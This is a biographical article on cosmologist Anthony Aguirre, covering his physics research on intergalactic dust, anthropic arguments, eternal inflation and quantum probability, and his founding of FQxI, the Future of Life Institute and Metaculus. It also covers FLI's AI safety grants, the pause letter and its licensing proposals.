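# Anthony Aguirre: from cosmologist to head of the Future of Life Institute

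## Physics training and research in cosmology

Anthony Aguirre (born July 23, 1973) is an American theoretical cosmologist who now heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). He is its President and CEO, according to the institute's undated profile page, *Anthony Aguirre*. He publicly argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation.

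Aguirre told UC Santa Cruz Magazine (2019) that his interest in physics began with a high-school calculation of why a spinning gyroscope rights itself. His 2008 CV, hosted online by the Fetzer Franklin Fund, lists his degrees and early posts. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics at Brown University in 1995, then a master's (1998) and a doctorate (2000) in astronomy at Harvard, where Lars Hernquist and David Layzer supervised his thesis on intergalactic dust and metals. He was a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 2000 to 2003. The University of California, Santa Cruz, hired him as an assistant professor in 2003 and promoted him to associate professor in 2007. UC Santa Cruz's *Physicist Anthony Aguirre appointed to endowed chair in physics of information* (September 2016) lists him as a full professor and the new holder of the Faggin Family Presidential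 Chair for the Physics of Information. The chair was established in 2015 with a $500,000 gift from the physicist and inventor Federico Faggin, which the university's regents matched.

Many of the papers listed in Aguirre's 2008 CV deal with how heavy elements got out of galaxies and into the thin gas between them. His best-known early idea grew out of the same subject.

### Dust or cosmic acceleration?

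In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant type Ia supernovae looked dimmer than expected. These exploding stars all reach nearly the same brightness, after a correction for how fast they fade, so their apparent brightness gives their distance. The redshift of their light shows how much space has stretched since the light set out. The supernovae seemed too far away for their redshifts, and both teams concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, presumably because of a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space. Aguirre, then a graduate student, asked whether something was blocking the light instead.

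At redshift 0.5, when the universe was two-thirds its present size, the supernovae are only 0.15 to 0.2 magnitudes fainter than they would be in a low-density universe with no cosmological constant, according to Aguirre's *Intergalactic Dust and Observations of Type Ia Supernovae* (1999). That is roughly 13 to 17 per cent less light. Explaining the observations in a universe with the critical density of matter, just enough for gravity to balance the expansion, would require about 0.4 magnitudes of dimming, or 31 per cent less light.

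Ordinary dust dims blue light more than red, and the two teams had used the colours of the supernovae to correct for it. Aguirre's first answer, in *Dust Versus Cosmic Acceleration* (1999), was dust made of thin needles of crystallised carbon, which absorb all visible colours almost equally. He calculated that such needles would redden light by 0.06 magnitudes for each magnitude of dimming, compared with 0.32 for dust in our own galaxy, so the usual correction would miss most of the dimming.

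In his longer paper of the same year, Aguirre used ordinary grains of graphite and silicate instead of needles and followed them out of their galaxy. The pressure of starlight expels large grains more easily than small ones, and hot gas around the galaxy then erodes the grains that leave. A grain 0.1 micrometres in radius loses about a twentieth of its radius on the way, while one of 0.01 micrometres vanishes within about 500 million years. Because small grains cause most of the reddening, the surviving dust is nearly grey, though it still holds about 40 per cent of the original mass. From the amount of heavy elements that stars had made, the share lying outside galaxies and the share locked in surviving dust, Aguirre estimated the density of intergalactic dust at 15 to 45 millionths of the critical density. Explaining the supernova observations required about 40 millionths, near the top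 of that range. The resulting reddening of 0.025 magnitudes was within the observational errors of the time.

The explanation's weak point was that it required evenly spread dust. Clumps would dim some supernovae more than others, and the observed scatter left little room for that. *Simulating the effects of intergalactic grey dust* (2000) supported this objection with computer models of the cosmic gas. Only a fairly smooth spread of dust could mimic the effect of cosmic acceleration, and such a spread would be strange because it would have to avoid the regions that make the dust.

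Aguirre himself helped develop the test that counted against the idea. Dust that absorbs starlight warms up and re-emits the energy as far-infrared radiation. In *Cosmological Constant or Intergalactic Dust?* (2000), Aguirre and Haiman computed that glow and compared it with the far-infrared background that NASA's COBE satellite had measured over the whole sky. In their standard model, the grains are 7 to 10 degrees above absolute zero and supply at least 75 per cent of the background between 300 and 1,000 micrometres, and practically all of it at 850. Astronomers had by then traced only 20 to 30 per cent of the 850-micrometre light to individual sources, so the dust was marginally possible in a low-density universe. In a universe with the critical density of matter, it would have produced nearly twice the light observed. The calculation also excluded many versions of the needle-shaped grains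 Aguirre had proposed, those more than about six times as long as they were thick.

The remaining step was to count the sources. According to *The Cosmic Infrared Background*, those identified by 2001 accounted for almost all of the background at 850 micrometres. *The Role of Dust in Producing the Cosmic Infrared Background* gives a lower figure, over 50 per cent, but even that leaves too little for dust that should have supplied nearly all of the background.

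More distant supernovae provided the second test of Aguirre's dust hypothesis. In 1999 he had predicted that at redshift 1.5 the dust and cosmological constant models would differ by 0.2 to 0.3 magnitudes, because dust keeps dimming light with distance. Riess, Strolger and colleagues (2004), in *Type Ia Supernova Discoveries at z>1 From the Hubble Space Telescope*, added 16 supernovae, including six of the seven most distant then known, and found with more than 99 per cent confidence that the expansion had slowed before it sped up. *Observational Constraints on the Nature of the Dark Energy* describes supernovae becoming slightly dimmer with redshift and then slightly brighter, relative to an empty universe, a pattern that simple dust cannot produce.

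One version of the dust explanation remained possible for a while, in which galaxies replenish the dust at exactly the rate at which expansion thins it out. *New Hubble Space Telescope Discoveries of Type Ia Supernovae at z>1* cites two results against it. The colours of 11,694 quasars limit very grey dust to less than 0.1 magnitudes of dimming at redshift 1, and the absence of an X-ray halo around one remote quasar limits large grains to under one per cent out to redshift 0.5. *Universe opacity and Type ia supernova dimming* (2019) still defends the idea, arguing that astronomers rejected it without full justification. Several independent measurements count against it, including two tests that Aguirre had proposed.

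### A cold Big Bang against anthropic arguments

At Princeton, Aguirre turned to anthropic arguments, which account for a feature of the universe by pointing out that if it were different, nobody would be there to notice. Cosmologists had used such arguments to explain the cosmological constant, the number of photons per baryon (a proton or neutron), and Q, the strength of the ripples in the early universe from which galaxies grew. Q is about one part in 100,000. If it were ten times smaller, gas could not cool into galaxies, and if it were ten times larger, galaxies would be so crowded that passing stars would disrupt most planetary orbits.

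In *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments* (2001), Aguirre set out when an anthropic argument can explain the values of the physical constants. Suppose the constants vary from region to region. Let P be the probability that a randomly chosen baryon is in a region with given values, and let ξ (xi) be the number of observers per baryon that such a region produces. The probability that an observer measures those values is then proportional to P × ξ. The argument explains our values only if this product has one clear peak and our values lie near it. The usual practice was to change one constant by a factor of ten, hold the rest fixed and show that ξ falls sharply. Aguirre objected that changing several constants at once, or one of them by many powers of ten, might lead to quite different physics in which life is possible again.

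He then built such a case from the cold Big Bang, an old model that Layzer had worked on in the 1970s. Our universe has about two billion photons per baryon; the cold one has about one. In Aguirre's example, nuclear reactions in the first moments turn about 15 per cent of matter into helium and make roughly as much of the heavier elements, including carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, as the Sun contains. With Q between a thousand and a million times smaller than ours, stars could begin to form about a hundred years after the Big Bang. They would form in dense swarms, where close encounters between stars could endanger planets, but Aguirre calculated that enough stars would escape before having one. His test for life was deliberately conservative, requiring a Sun-like star with heavy elements to remain undisturbed for five billion years, and the cold universe seemed to pass it.

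So ξ has at least two widely separated peaks, and the choice between them depends on P, which nobody knows how to calculate. A defender of anthropic reasoning can reply that the second peak hardly matters if physics almost never produces cold universes. Aguirre discussed that possibility himself, noting that some early-universe processes would tend to wipe out the mix of particles he needed, although he listed ways around this. He was also unsure whether the first gas clouds would break up into stars of the Sun's mass, and whether planets would survive nearby supernovae.

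*Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, from 2004, goes further and treats the result as a reason to look for some other explanation of the constants altogether. That seems too strong, because the example weakens arguments that vary one constant at a time but not those that could supply P. Aguirre also kept working in the field. His CV lists a 2005 paper with Max Tegmark on multiple universes and cosmic coincidences, and two papers with Steven Gratton and Matthew Johnson on the difficulty of assigning probabilities when there are infinitely many regions.

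### Inflation without a beginning

The most likely source of all those regions is inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the early universe. Eternal inflation is the hypothesis that this expansion, once begun, always continues somewhere. Bubbles of ordinary space form and grow, but the space between them expands too fast for them to fill it, so new ones keep appearing. Our observable universe would lie inside one of them. The multiverse is the whole set of these bubble universes, most of which we could never observe.

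If inflation need not end, did it need to start? *The Impossibility of Steady-State Inflation*, from 1994, has an argument that it did, and later theorems seemed to confirm this. Aguirre and Gratton, in *Steady-State Eternal Inflation* (2002), looked at what the theorems actually establish. Steadily inflating space has the metric

ds² = −dt² + e^(2Ht) (dx² + dy² + dz²),

where H is the constant expansion rate. A traveller at rest in this space has an infinite past. For one who moves, with v fixing the motion, the time elapsed on the traveller's own clock is the integral of dt / √(1 + v² e^(−2Ht)), and this stays finite even when the starting time goes back to minus infinity. Moving clocks therefore run out of past, and the theorems take this to mean that the space is incomplete.

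Aguirre and Gratton accepted the mathematics and proposed that a second inflating universe lies across the boundary. Time there runs the other way, so in both halves it flows away from the boundary. Nothing can cross, because it would have to travel into its own past. The troublesome paths therefore exist mathematically, but no particle follows them. The two halves can even be the same universe, if each point is identified with its opposite.

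Aguirre and Gratton acknowledged problems with the model. With bubbles added, the regions still inflating at any moment form a fractal that has infinite volume but fills a vanishing fraction of space, which forces a weaker version of the usual assumption that the universe is uniform on large scales. *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*, from the same year, raised the more basic objection that the model's arrow of time is put in by hand. Inflation had appealed to many physicists because it promised to produce a universe like ours from almost any start, whereas this model requires choosing the state of the universe for all time. The objection is fair, because although Aguirre and Gratton showed that the theorems do not force a first moment, the boundary in their model carries a special condition much as a beginning would.

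### Traces of other bubbles

Aguirre worked with Johnson on a possible way to test a theory of otherwise unobservable universes. If another bubble universe formed close enough to ours, the two would collide, and the collision might leave a mark on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that survives from the early universe. Physicists had assumed that an observer would have to be very lucky to have such a collision in view. In *Towards observable signatures of other bubble universes*, Aguirre, Johnson and Shomer (2007) calculated the number of collisions and their size on the sky, and found that under certain assumptions many would be in view from most positions inside a bubble.

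Even a collision within our view may leave no visible mark. *Surviving the crash* (2008), a later paper in the series, sets three conditions: observers must be able to exist after the collision, they must not be exceptionally rare, and the effect must be large enough to see. In some cases the collision shrinks to a patch of sky too small to see. Researchers were still simulating what a collision would look like in *Simulating the Universe(s) III* (2015). Johnson also joined a search of the microwave map from NASA's WMAP satellite, which found no convincing trace. That result does little to weaken eternal inflation, since the theory is equally compatible with collisions too rare or too faint to see. For the same reason, the search could have confirmed the theory but not refuted it. It is also open to question whether inflation is eternal, and *How generic is eternal inflation?* (2021) cites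 work on conditions under which it is not.

### Quantum probability in an infinite space

Seen from inside, each bubble can be an infinite universe. In a 2010 paper, *Born in an Infinite Universe*, Aguirre, Tegmark and Layzer used that infinity to try to replace the Born rule, which textbooks add to quantum mechanics as a separate postulate, with counting. Quantum mechanics assigns an amplitude to every possible result of a measurement, and the Born rule turns each amplitude into a probability by squaring its size. In an infinite space that is statistically uniform, any finite laboratory recurs infinitely often, with the same equipment in the same quantum state, and the copies are too far apart for any contact.

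Take a particle whose spin has a squared amplitude of 0.7 for "up" and 0.3 for "down", and let N identical laboratories each measure one. The joint quantum state is the product of N single states. Multiplied out, it is a sum of 2^N terms, one for every possible list of results. A list with k ups has the weight, or squared length, 0.7^k × 0.3^(N−k). There are N!/(k!(N−k)!) such lists, so together they weigh

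N!/(k!(N−k)!) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(N−k).

This is the distribution for tosses of a biased coin. It peaks where the fraction k/N equals 0.7, and its width shrinks as N grows, from about 0.046 for a hundred laboratories to 0.0005 for a million. Lists whose fraction differs from 0.7 by more than a margin ε have a total weight of at most 2e^(−2ε²N). For a margin of one percentage point and 100,000 laboratories, that weight is below one part in a hundred million. With infinitely many laboratories, the weight is zero for any margin.

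Every surviving term therefore describes a space in which exactly 70 per cent of the laboratories find "up". The terms differ only in which laboratories these are, and nobody inside could tell one space from another. Probability then reflects ordinary ignorance, because seven in ten copies of an experimenter will see "up", and an experimenter who has not yet looked does not know which copy they are. Aguirre and Tegmark called this the cosmological interpretation of quantum mechanics.

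The problem is how the argument weights the lists. If we count every list equally, most have close to half ups, whatever the amplitudes are. The argument gets 0.7 only by discarding lists of small squared length, which assumes the importance of squared length that the Born rule asserts. One reply is that with infinitely many copies the discarded part has length zero, and a vector of zero length is not a state in quantum theory. This reply fails for any finite number of copies, however large, so the argument requires space to be truly infinite and the infinite case to behave as the limit of the finite ones. No experiment has settled the matter, and it is hard to see how one could, because the interpretation predicts the same laboratory results as the textbook rule.

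### Information, entropy and *Cosmological Koans*

Information became the subject of Aguirre's chair at UC Santa Cruz. On his appointment, he told the university that physics is usually thought to concern matter, energy, space and time, but "in many cases it is also about information". He planned to apply theorems from chemistry and biophysics to the large-scale structure of the universe, and tools from computer science to evolution. He worked with Josh Deutsch, a biophysicist at the same university, on a project of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which Aguirre had founded with Tegmark.

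The collaboration produced a definition of entropy, a measure of disorder. The standard quantum version never changes for an isolated system, although disorder in the everyday sense grows. With Deutsch and Dominik Šafránek, Aguirre developed observational entropy, which depends on what an observer can measure. If a coarse measurement finds the system in class i with probability p_i, and that class contains V_i distinct quantum states, the entropy is the sum over all classes of −p_i ln(p_i/V_i). It can grow as an isolated system moves into classes with many states. *New Scientist* quoted Aguirre in a December 2019 article on efforts to redefine entropy in quantum terms, according to UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC in the news*.

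His book *Cosmological Koans* came out in May of that year. It uses a series of koans, the short and often paradoxical stories of Zen Buddhism, to connect the objective world of fundamental physics with each person's view from inside it. Aguirre told UC Santa Cruz Magazine that our grasp of reality is "an interplay between the questioner and the world that's providing the answers", and that the book had let him work through ideas that would have been difficult to put in a scientific paper.

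## Founding FQxI, the Future of Life Institute and Metaculus, 2005 to 2022

Physicists often frowned on the kind of questions Aguirre liked, and ideas such as eternal inflation and the multiverse had trouble gaining acceptance in established circles, according to UC Santa Cruz Magazine. In 2005 he and Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, founded FQxI to fund such research. Aguirre also co-founded FLI in 2014 and the forecasting site Metaculus in 2015, while keeping his professorship.

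### FQxI and the Templeton money

Tegmark announced the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in October 2005, at a symposium that the John Templeton Foundation held in Berkeley for the physicist Charles Townes's 90th birthday. The foundation, which promotes reconciliation between science and religion, was to provide about $6 million in grants over the first four years, according to *Foundational Questions Institute* (Schwarzschild, 2005). FQxI became a legal entity only in February 2006, which is why UC Santa Cruz Magazine dates its founding to 2005 and FQxI's *About Us* page dates it to 2006.

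Aguirre explained the institute's purpose in *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, a guest post that the physicist Sean Carroll published on the blog Cosmic Variance in March 2006. Projects had to be foundational, meaning that they might change our understanding of reality at the deepest level, and unconventional, meaning rigorous but too speculative or risky to find money elsewhere. Government agencies preferred proven methods that were likely to work. Aguirre thought this preference produced a great deal of excellent science but neglected some very interesting questions. Besides ordinary grants, FQxI planned conferences, essay contests and small grants for travel and workshops.

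FQxI's first grant round received 172 proposals requesting $23 million in total, according to the blog post *The Templeton Foundation*. At the end of July 2006, FQxI awarded $2.2 million to 30 physicists, according to Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006).

Some scientists worried about the source of the money, and one fear was that Templeton would steer physics towards religious ends. Aguirre explained that outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed each proposal before he and Tegmark chose the winners. Templeton had no say over individual grants beyond requiring that they fit FQxI's charter. Aguirre was open about the foundation's interest in the subject, and the charter said that answers to foundational questions would inform theology and religious belief. He was already looking for other donors, as Templeton had encouraged him to do.

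Some also feared that Templeton would gain respectability from its association with good physics. Aguirre replied that the foundation had given a large sum to science without conditions, so if this reflected well on it, "they deserve it".

Carroll was a useful judge of the dispute because he thought reconciling science with religion was completely misguided and had turned down Templeton money before. FQxI's link to Templeton also kept him from applying for a grant. In *Foundational Questioners Announced*, he called the first grants a very good list with "nothing in there about finding God by doing theoretical physics". He still had a worry, which he described as extremely mild, that the publicity would help Templeton's larger purpose. He had some reason to worry, because the Boston Globe's report, as Physics Today summarised it, presented the grants as funding for physics "with potential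 theological implications". Carroll later joined FQxI's scientific advisory council.

The list of winners is better evidence of independence than the institute's rules, because it shows which projects the money funded. It is weaker evidence that FQxI was filling a gap. Carroll thought almost all of the projects could have won government money, though perhaps with more difficulty. FQxI found other donors, including the Fetzer Institute, though one of them was a second Templeton charity. FQxI has now awarded more than $29 million, on subjects from the arrow of time to the nature of consciousness.

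### The Future of Life Institute and the first AI safety grants

FLI began in March 2014 with five founders: Aguirre, Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. They wanted to steer powerful technologies in a better direction. In an interview published in February 2025, Aguirre told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that when FLI began, AI "was just starting to work a little bit". AGI seemed decades away, he said, and thinking about it was "pleasantly abstract".

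The institute was small in 2014, when it took in $201,329 and spent $22,410, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Aguirre sat on its board, first as a director and from 2020 as secretary, and was not paid until 2021.

FLI's first large project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for AI researchers from universities and industry. Many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Elon Musk attended, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and then promised FLI $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for law, economics, ethics and policy.

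FLI offered $6 million of Musk's gift in its first call for proposals and received nearly 300 applications. The terms required it to pay out $2 million a year for three years, so projects lasting only one or two years would have made it hard to use the full amount. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first round.

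Three of the 37 winning projects, including ones at UC Berkeley and Oxford, were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Others were about how an AI system could explain its decisions, how to keep weapons under human control, and how AI would affect the economy. Part of the money went to a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

Aguirre told Filan that FLI had funded "the first technical AI safety research grants". Open Philanthropy describes the grant programme more narrowly, as the first explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. This description is more likely to be right, because a small AI safety field already existed outside the universities. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received one of the FLI grants.

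Open Philanthropy was impressed by the winners and by how fast FLI had worked, but it found faults in the process. FLI's early figures had implied that more proposals were very strong than actually were. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, which gave large research groups less reason to apply. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, was under-represented. It also thought an all-volunteer organisation was cheap to run but somewhat risky.

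### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a second meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers drew up 23 principles for developing AI safely, covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and Stephen Hawking signed them. UC Santa Cruz Magazine reports nearly 1,300 signatories, while the institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports more than 3,800. The smaller number apparently covers only researchers in AI and robotics.

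Aguirre also testified before the California State Assembly in favour of ACR 215, Assembly member Kevin Kiley's resolution to endorse the principles. He probably spoke on June 19, 2018, the date of the only Assembly committee hearing listed in Digital Democracy's *ACR 215* (2018). The committee approved the resolution unanimously and more than 60 Assembly members added their names to it, according to a later Assembly analysis. The state Senate passed it unanimously on August 30. Aguirre called the vote "a historic step towards the advancement of beneficial AI".

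FLI acknowledged that the resolution created no enforceable rules, and unanimity is much easier to get for a text that binds nobody. Kiley even presented it as good for California's competitive edge. Research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles, which was similarly easy to do. Aguirre told Filan that in those years FLI could get the heads of AI labs into one room, "smiling and agreeing with each other", but by the time of the interview he was calling them "bitter rivals".

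### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Before 2021, FLI had never taken in more than $3.3 million in a year, and in 2020 it received less than half a million. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency with a reported value of $665.8 million.

FLI could not turn all of that into cash it could spend. Its 2021 tax filing, in ProPublica's database, shows $670.5 million in contributions from all donors and a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets. FLI ended the year with $537.1 million. In 2022 its investments lost another $150.8 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. FLI had only $2.4 million before the gift, so nearly all of these losses must have come out of Buterin's money. The losses total about $274 million, leaving roughly $390 million, or a little under three-fifths of the gift's reported value.

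Most of the remainder soon left FLI's accounts. FLI granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and finished that year with $11.6 million. FLI's *Finances* describes part of the gift as an endowment and says that endowment funds covered the gap between the institute's income and its $46.2 million of spending in 2025. FLI's own net assets were only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, so a related organisation presumably holds the endowment.

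Buterin attached no conditions and has no part in FLI's decisions, according to the same page. In July 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grant programme with his money. It also began to hire, and its spending on salaries below executive level rose from $129,158 in 2021 to $1.1 million in 2022.

### Metaculus

Metaculus began as a companion to FLI. Aguirre told Filan that anyone who wanted to steer the future needed some idea of what was likely to happen and who was good at predicting it. According to the EA Forum, he founded the site in November 2015 with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, then a colleague at UC Santa Cruz, and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Some biographies give 2014, perhaps because Aguirre describes Metaculus and FLI as starting at the same time. He was still managing the site in 2019. Deger Turan became its chief executive in 2024.

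In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) divided the accuracy of predictions into calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Their forecasts have high resolution if the probabilities are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads has perfect calibration and very low resolution, while someone who is certain of winning the lottery has very poor calibration and perfect resolution. Aguirre thought that poor calibration did more damage. An insurer can set sensible prices without knowing which drivers will crash, as long as its probabilities are right.

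Experts who refused to give a number frustrated him most. He imagined a scientist asking an expert whether global warming could turn Earth into another Venus. The expert answers that it isn't very likely, but won't say whether that means 0.0001, 1 or 10 per cent. Nobody can use such an answer to decide how much to spend on preventing this rather than nuclear war or an engineered virus.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate, so Aguirre proposed breaking a rare event into steps. One route to nuclear war might start with protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia. NATO might then send more troops, demonstrators might die, and the violence might grow into a military conflict. The chance of each step, given the ones before it, is much easier to estimate than the chance of nuclear war, and multiplying these chances gives the chance of the whole route. With invented chances of 20, 50, 30 and 10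 per cent, that is 0.3 per cent. Many such chains would make up a rough map of possible futures, and Aguirre wrote that a flawed map "is much better than no map".

Drawing it would take many contributors, a way to find the best forecasters, and a system to combine their predictions. Aguirre had evidence that this could work. A research programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had found that forecasting is a lasting skill that people can learn, and that combined forecasts can be well calibrated even for complex political events.

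Suppose five people on Metaculus put the chance of an event at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 95 per cent. The site's community forecast is the median, or middle value, with extra weight for recent predictions. If all five predictions are equally recent, the forecast is 75 per cent. It would still be 75 per cent if the highest prediction rose from 95 to 99, so a single extreme opinion has limited influence on the forecast.

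When the answer is known, the site scores each person. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × log₂(p / 0.5),

where p is the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores zero. For three of the five people the scores would be:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 75% |
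|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +12 |
| 75% | +58 | −100 | +19 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | −14 |

The person who said 95 per cent gets the most points if the event happens, but loses so many if it does not that the gamble is a bad one. If the true chance is 75 per cent, no forecast scores better on average than 75 per cent. The scoring therefore rewards high resolution only when calibration is also good, and gives people a reason to report what they believe.

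UC Santa Cruz Magazine reported in 2019 that Metaculus's combined forecasts often came "pretty close" to real events. Aguirre cites the war in Ukraine as a success. He told Filan that Metaculus gave it a much higher probability than most people did, and he thinks some people left the country because of the forecast. But one event is weak evidence of accuracy. Checking whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes a long record of questions, including those where the site gave a high probability and the event didn't happen.

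When Filan also asked how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little." He said that once people have agreed on exactly what they are asking, it hardly ever matters whether the chance is 70 or 80 per cent, because they would do the same thing either way. The forecasts also rarely surprised him, and he could think of very few cases where he had expected about 90 per cent and the site's forecast was 10.

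Writing the questions had helped more. To put something on Metaculus, people have to work out which decision they face, what they would need to know to make it, and how to turn that into events that will clearly either happen or not by a given date. Aguirre found this valuable almost regardless of the resulting forecasts. He also valued knowing who had a good forecasting record.

This departs less from his 2016 essay than it seems to. The Estonia example was already an exercise in writing precise questions, and the expert who annoyed him was refusing to choose between 0.0001 and 10 per cent, a far bigger gap than between 70 and 80. He still thought gaps of that kind mattered, telling Filan that the difference between 1 and 10 per cent is huge, though people who don't often think in probabilities tend to miss it. He believed that forecasts of when AGI will arrive carried the most weight in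 AI safety. He said that whether the Metaculus forecast is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in the field work on.

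## From professor to full-time head of the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre worked for FLI without pay until 2021. By 2026 he was its chief executive and had left the regular faculty at UC Santa Cruz. FLI had funded research and brought the heads of AI companies together, but over the same years it came to publicly oppose what those companies are trying to build.

### Vice-President, Executive Director, President

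Aguirre was the Future of Life Institute's Vice-President for Policy and Strategy in September 2022, when the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, held a discussion on whether the EU should regulate general-purpose AI. At the Nobel Week Dialogue in Stockholm that December, he was the institute's Vice-President for Policy and Research. In an undated biography from a French peace forum, he is its Executive Vice-President. The three titles seem to describe the same job.

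He then became Executive Director, probably in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists him with that title, but FLI finished the report after March 2024 and may have used the title he held by then. The earliest firm date is February 2025, when Filan published an interview in which Aguirre said he was running FLI "pretty much full-time". He still had his professorship and his students.

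Tegmark was FLI's President throughout this period. In August 2025 the online magazine AI Frontiers introduced Aguirre as FLI's Executive Director. By April 10, 2026 he was President and CEO, according to FLI's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), which condemned violence against the head of OpenAI. FLI's *Our people* now lists Tegmark as Founder and Chair.

Several official biographies of Aguirre are out of date. His profile page at the Future of Life Institute gives his title as "President and CEO" at the top, but the text below still lists him as Executive Director, Secretary of the Board and holder of the Faggin chair. Meia Chita-Tegmark is now the board's secretary, and the chair has ended.

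Aguirre held the Faggin chair from 2016 to 2025, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty Chairs and Professorships*. The university's *Department Directory* still listed him as a full professor in September 2025, but its *Faculty Directory* listed him as an adjunct professor by January 2026. Universities generally use the adjunct title for people outside the permanent faculty. The university's faculty list, revised in July 2026, omits him, but it also omits other physics adjuncts, so his absence doesn't mean he has cut ties with the department.

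### The pause letter

FLI published its best-known open letter on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors to check that labs followed them. If the labs would not stop, it wanted governments to make them. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the more than 33,000 people who eventually signed. At the end of the month, Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which scientists fail to get anyone to act on an approaching comet.

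No major lab paused, and almost two years later Aguirre told Filan, "We still call for a pause." FLI judges the letter by the debate it started. In its report on 2023, it saw the same urgency in stronger EU rules, hearings in the US Congress and the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

The letter probably made it easier for politicians to talk about such harm. It is much harder to say how much it contributed to the rest, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were worrying people anyway. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the argument over general-purpose AI had begun at least six months before the letter.

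Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers who study AI's social effects objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Sam Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about what to pause.

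The letter did mention propaganda and job losses, and it said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. FLI's later work also partly answers Gebru and Bender's objection. In 2024 it campaigned with the National Organization for Women and other groups to make everyone in the deepfake "supply chain" legally liable, and it has invited research proposals on how AI could concentrate power.

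Aguirre has moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, but by the time Filan interviewed him, Aguirre wanted to pause AGI development until there was a much better system for managing its risks.

Aguirre told Filan that FLI had started as "a more academic group" and had taken on more of an advocacy role since the pause letter. It had campaigned before, against autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, but those positions were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies". According to an older statement of purpose, still at the foot of FLI's staff page, the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support research on AI safety, whereas the letter was a call to impede that development. The slogan on FLI's home page is now "Fighting for a human future."

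### What FLI asks governments to do

FLI's main proposal at the time of the interview was a compulsory licence for the most powerful AI systems. Aguirre told Filan that the requirements would rise with a system's power and be close to zero for small or narrow systems. For the systems of that time, he wanted tests of capabilities and risks, which an independent third party would carry out or check before release. Companies often ran such tests already, but it was unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous, whereas under a licence a bad result could stop the release.

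Aguirre compared this to the rules for aircraft, cars and drugs, whose makers must show that a product is safe to some "quantitatively-defined level" before they sell it. The comparison supports the idea of outside approval, but engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will fail, and nobody could do the same for advanced AI. Russell made this point when he served on a panel that FLI set up in 2024 to assess AI companies, saying that no current activity provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". If regulators took the requirement literally, no developer could meet it, and licensing would amount to a ban.

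Aguirre accepts that consequence for superintelligence. He told Filan that nobody should build it without something like a mathematical proof of safety, which is not possible now. He compared people trying to control a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a chief executive to solve their problems. The executive knows more and is more persuasive, so the children will not be in charge. He argued that the problem of control may be unsolvable, so it is unwise to go ahead assuming that a solution will arrive in time.

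FLI has taken these demands to several governments. It worked on the EU's AI Act for years and argued for rules on general-purpose models. Two committees of the European Parliament moved the bill forward in May 2023 (Jones, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). The act came into force in August 2024, and FLI then built an online guide to the text. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the law a milestone "that we helped shape", which is plausible, but it is FLI's own assessment of its influence.

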